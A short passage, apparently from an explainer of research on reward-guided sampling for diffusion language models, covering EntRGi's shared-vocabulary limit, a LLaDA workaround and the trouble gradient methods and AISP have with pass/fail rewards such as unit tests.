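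The vocabulary requirement, which SEA also has, rules out many pairs of models. Tejaswi and colleagues tried a simple workaround with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that shared about half its tokens with each reward model. They gave no gradient to tokens without a counterpart. EntRGi still got higher rewards than best-of-4 on all three sets of prompts, although for this test they report only the reward that guided generation.

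Gradient-based methods also require a differentiable reward. This excludes some of the most reliable rewards, such as unit tests and proof checkers, which return pass or fail and have no gradient. AISP can use these in principle, since it needs only scores. But if all 32 responses in the first round fail, they get equal weights, and the new means are an average of random noise, with no information about where a correct response might lie.
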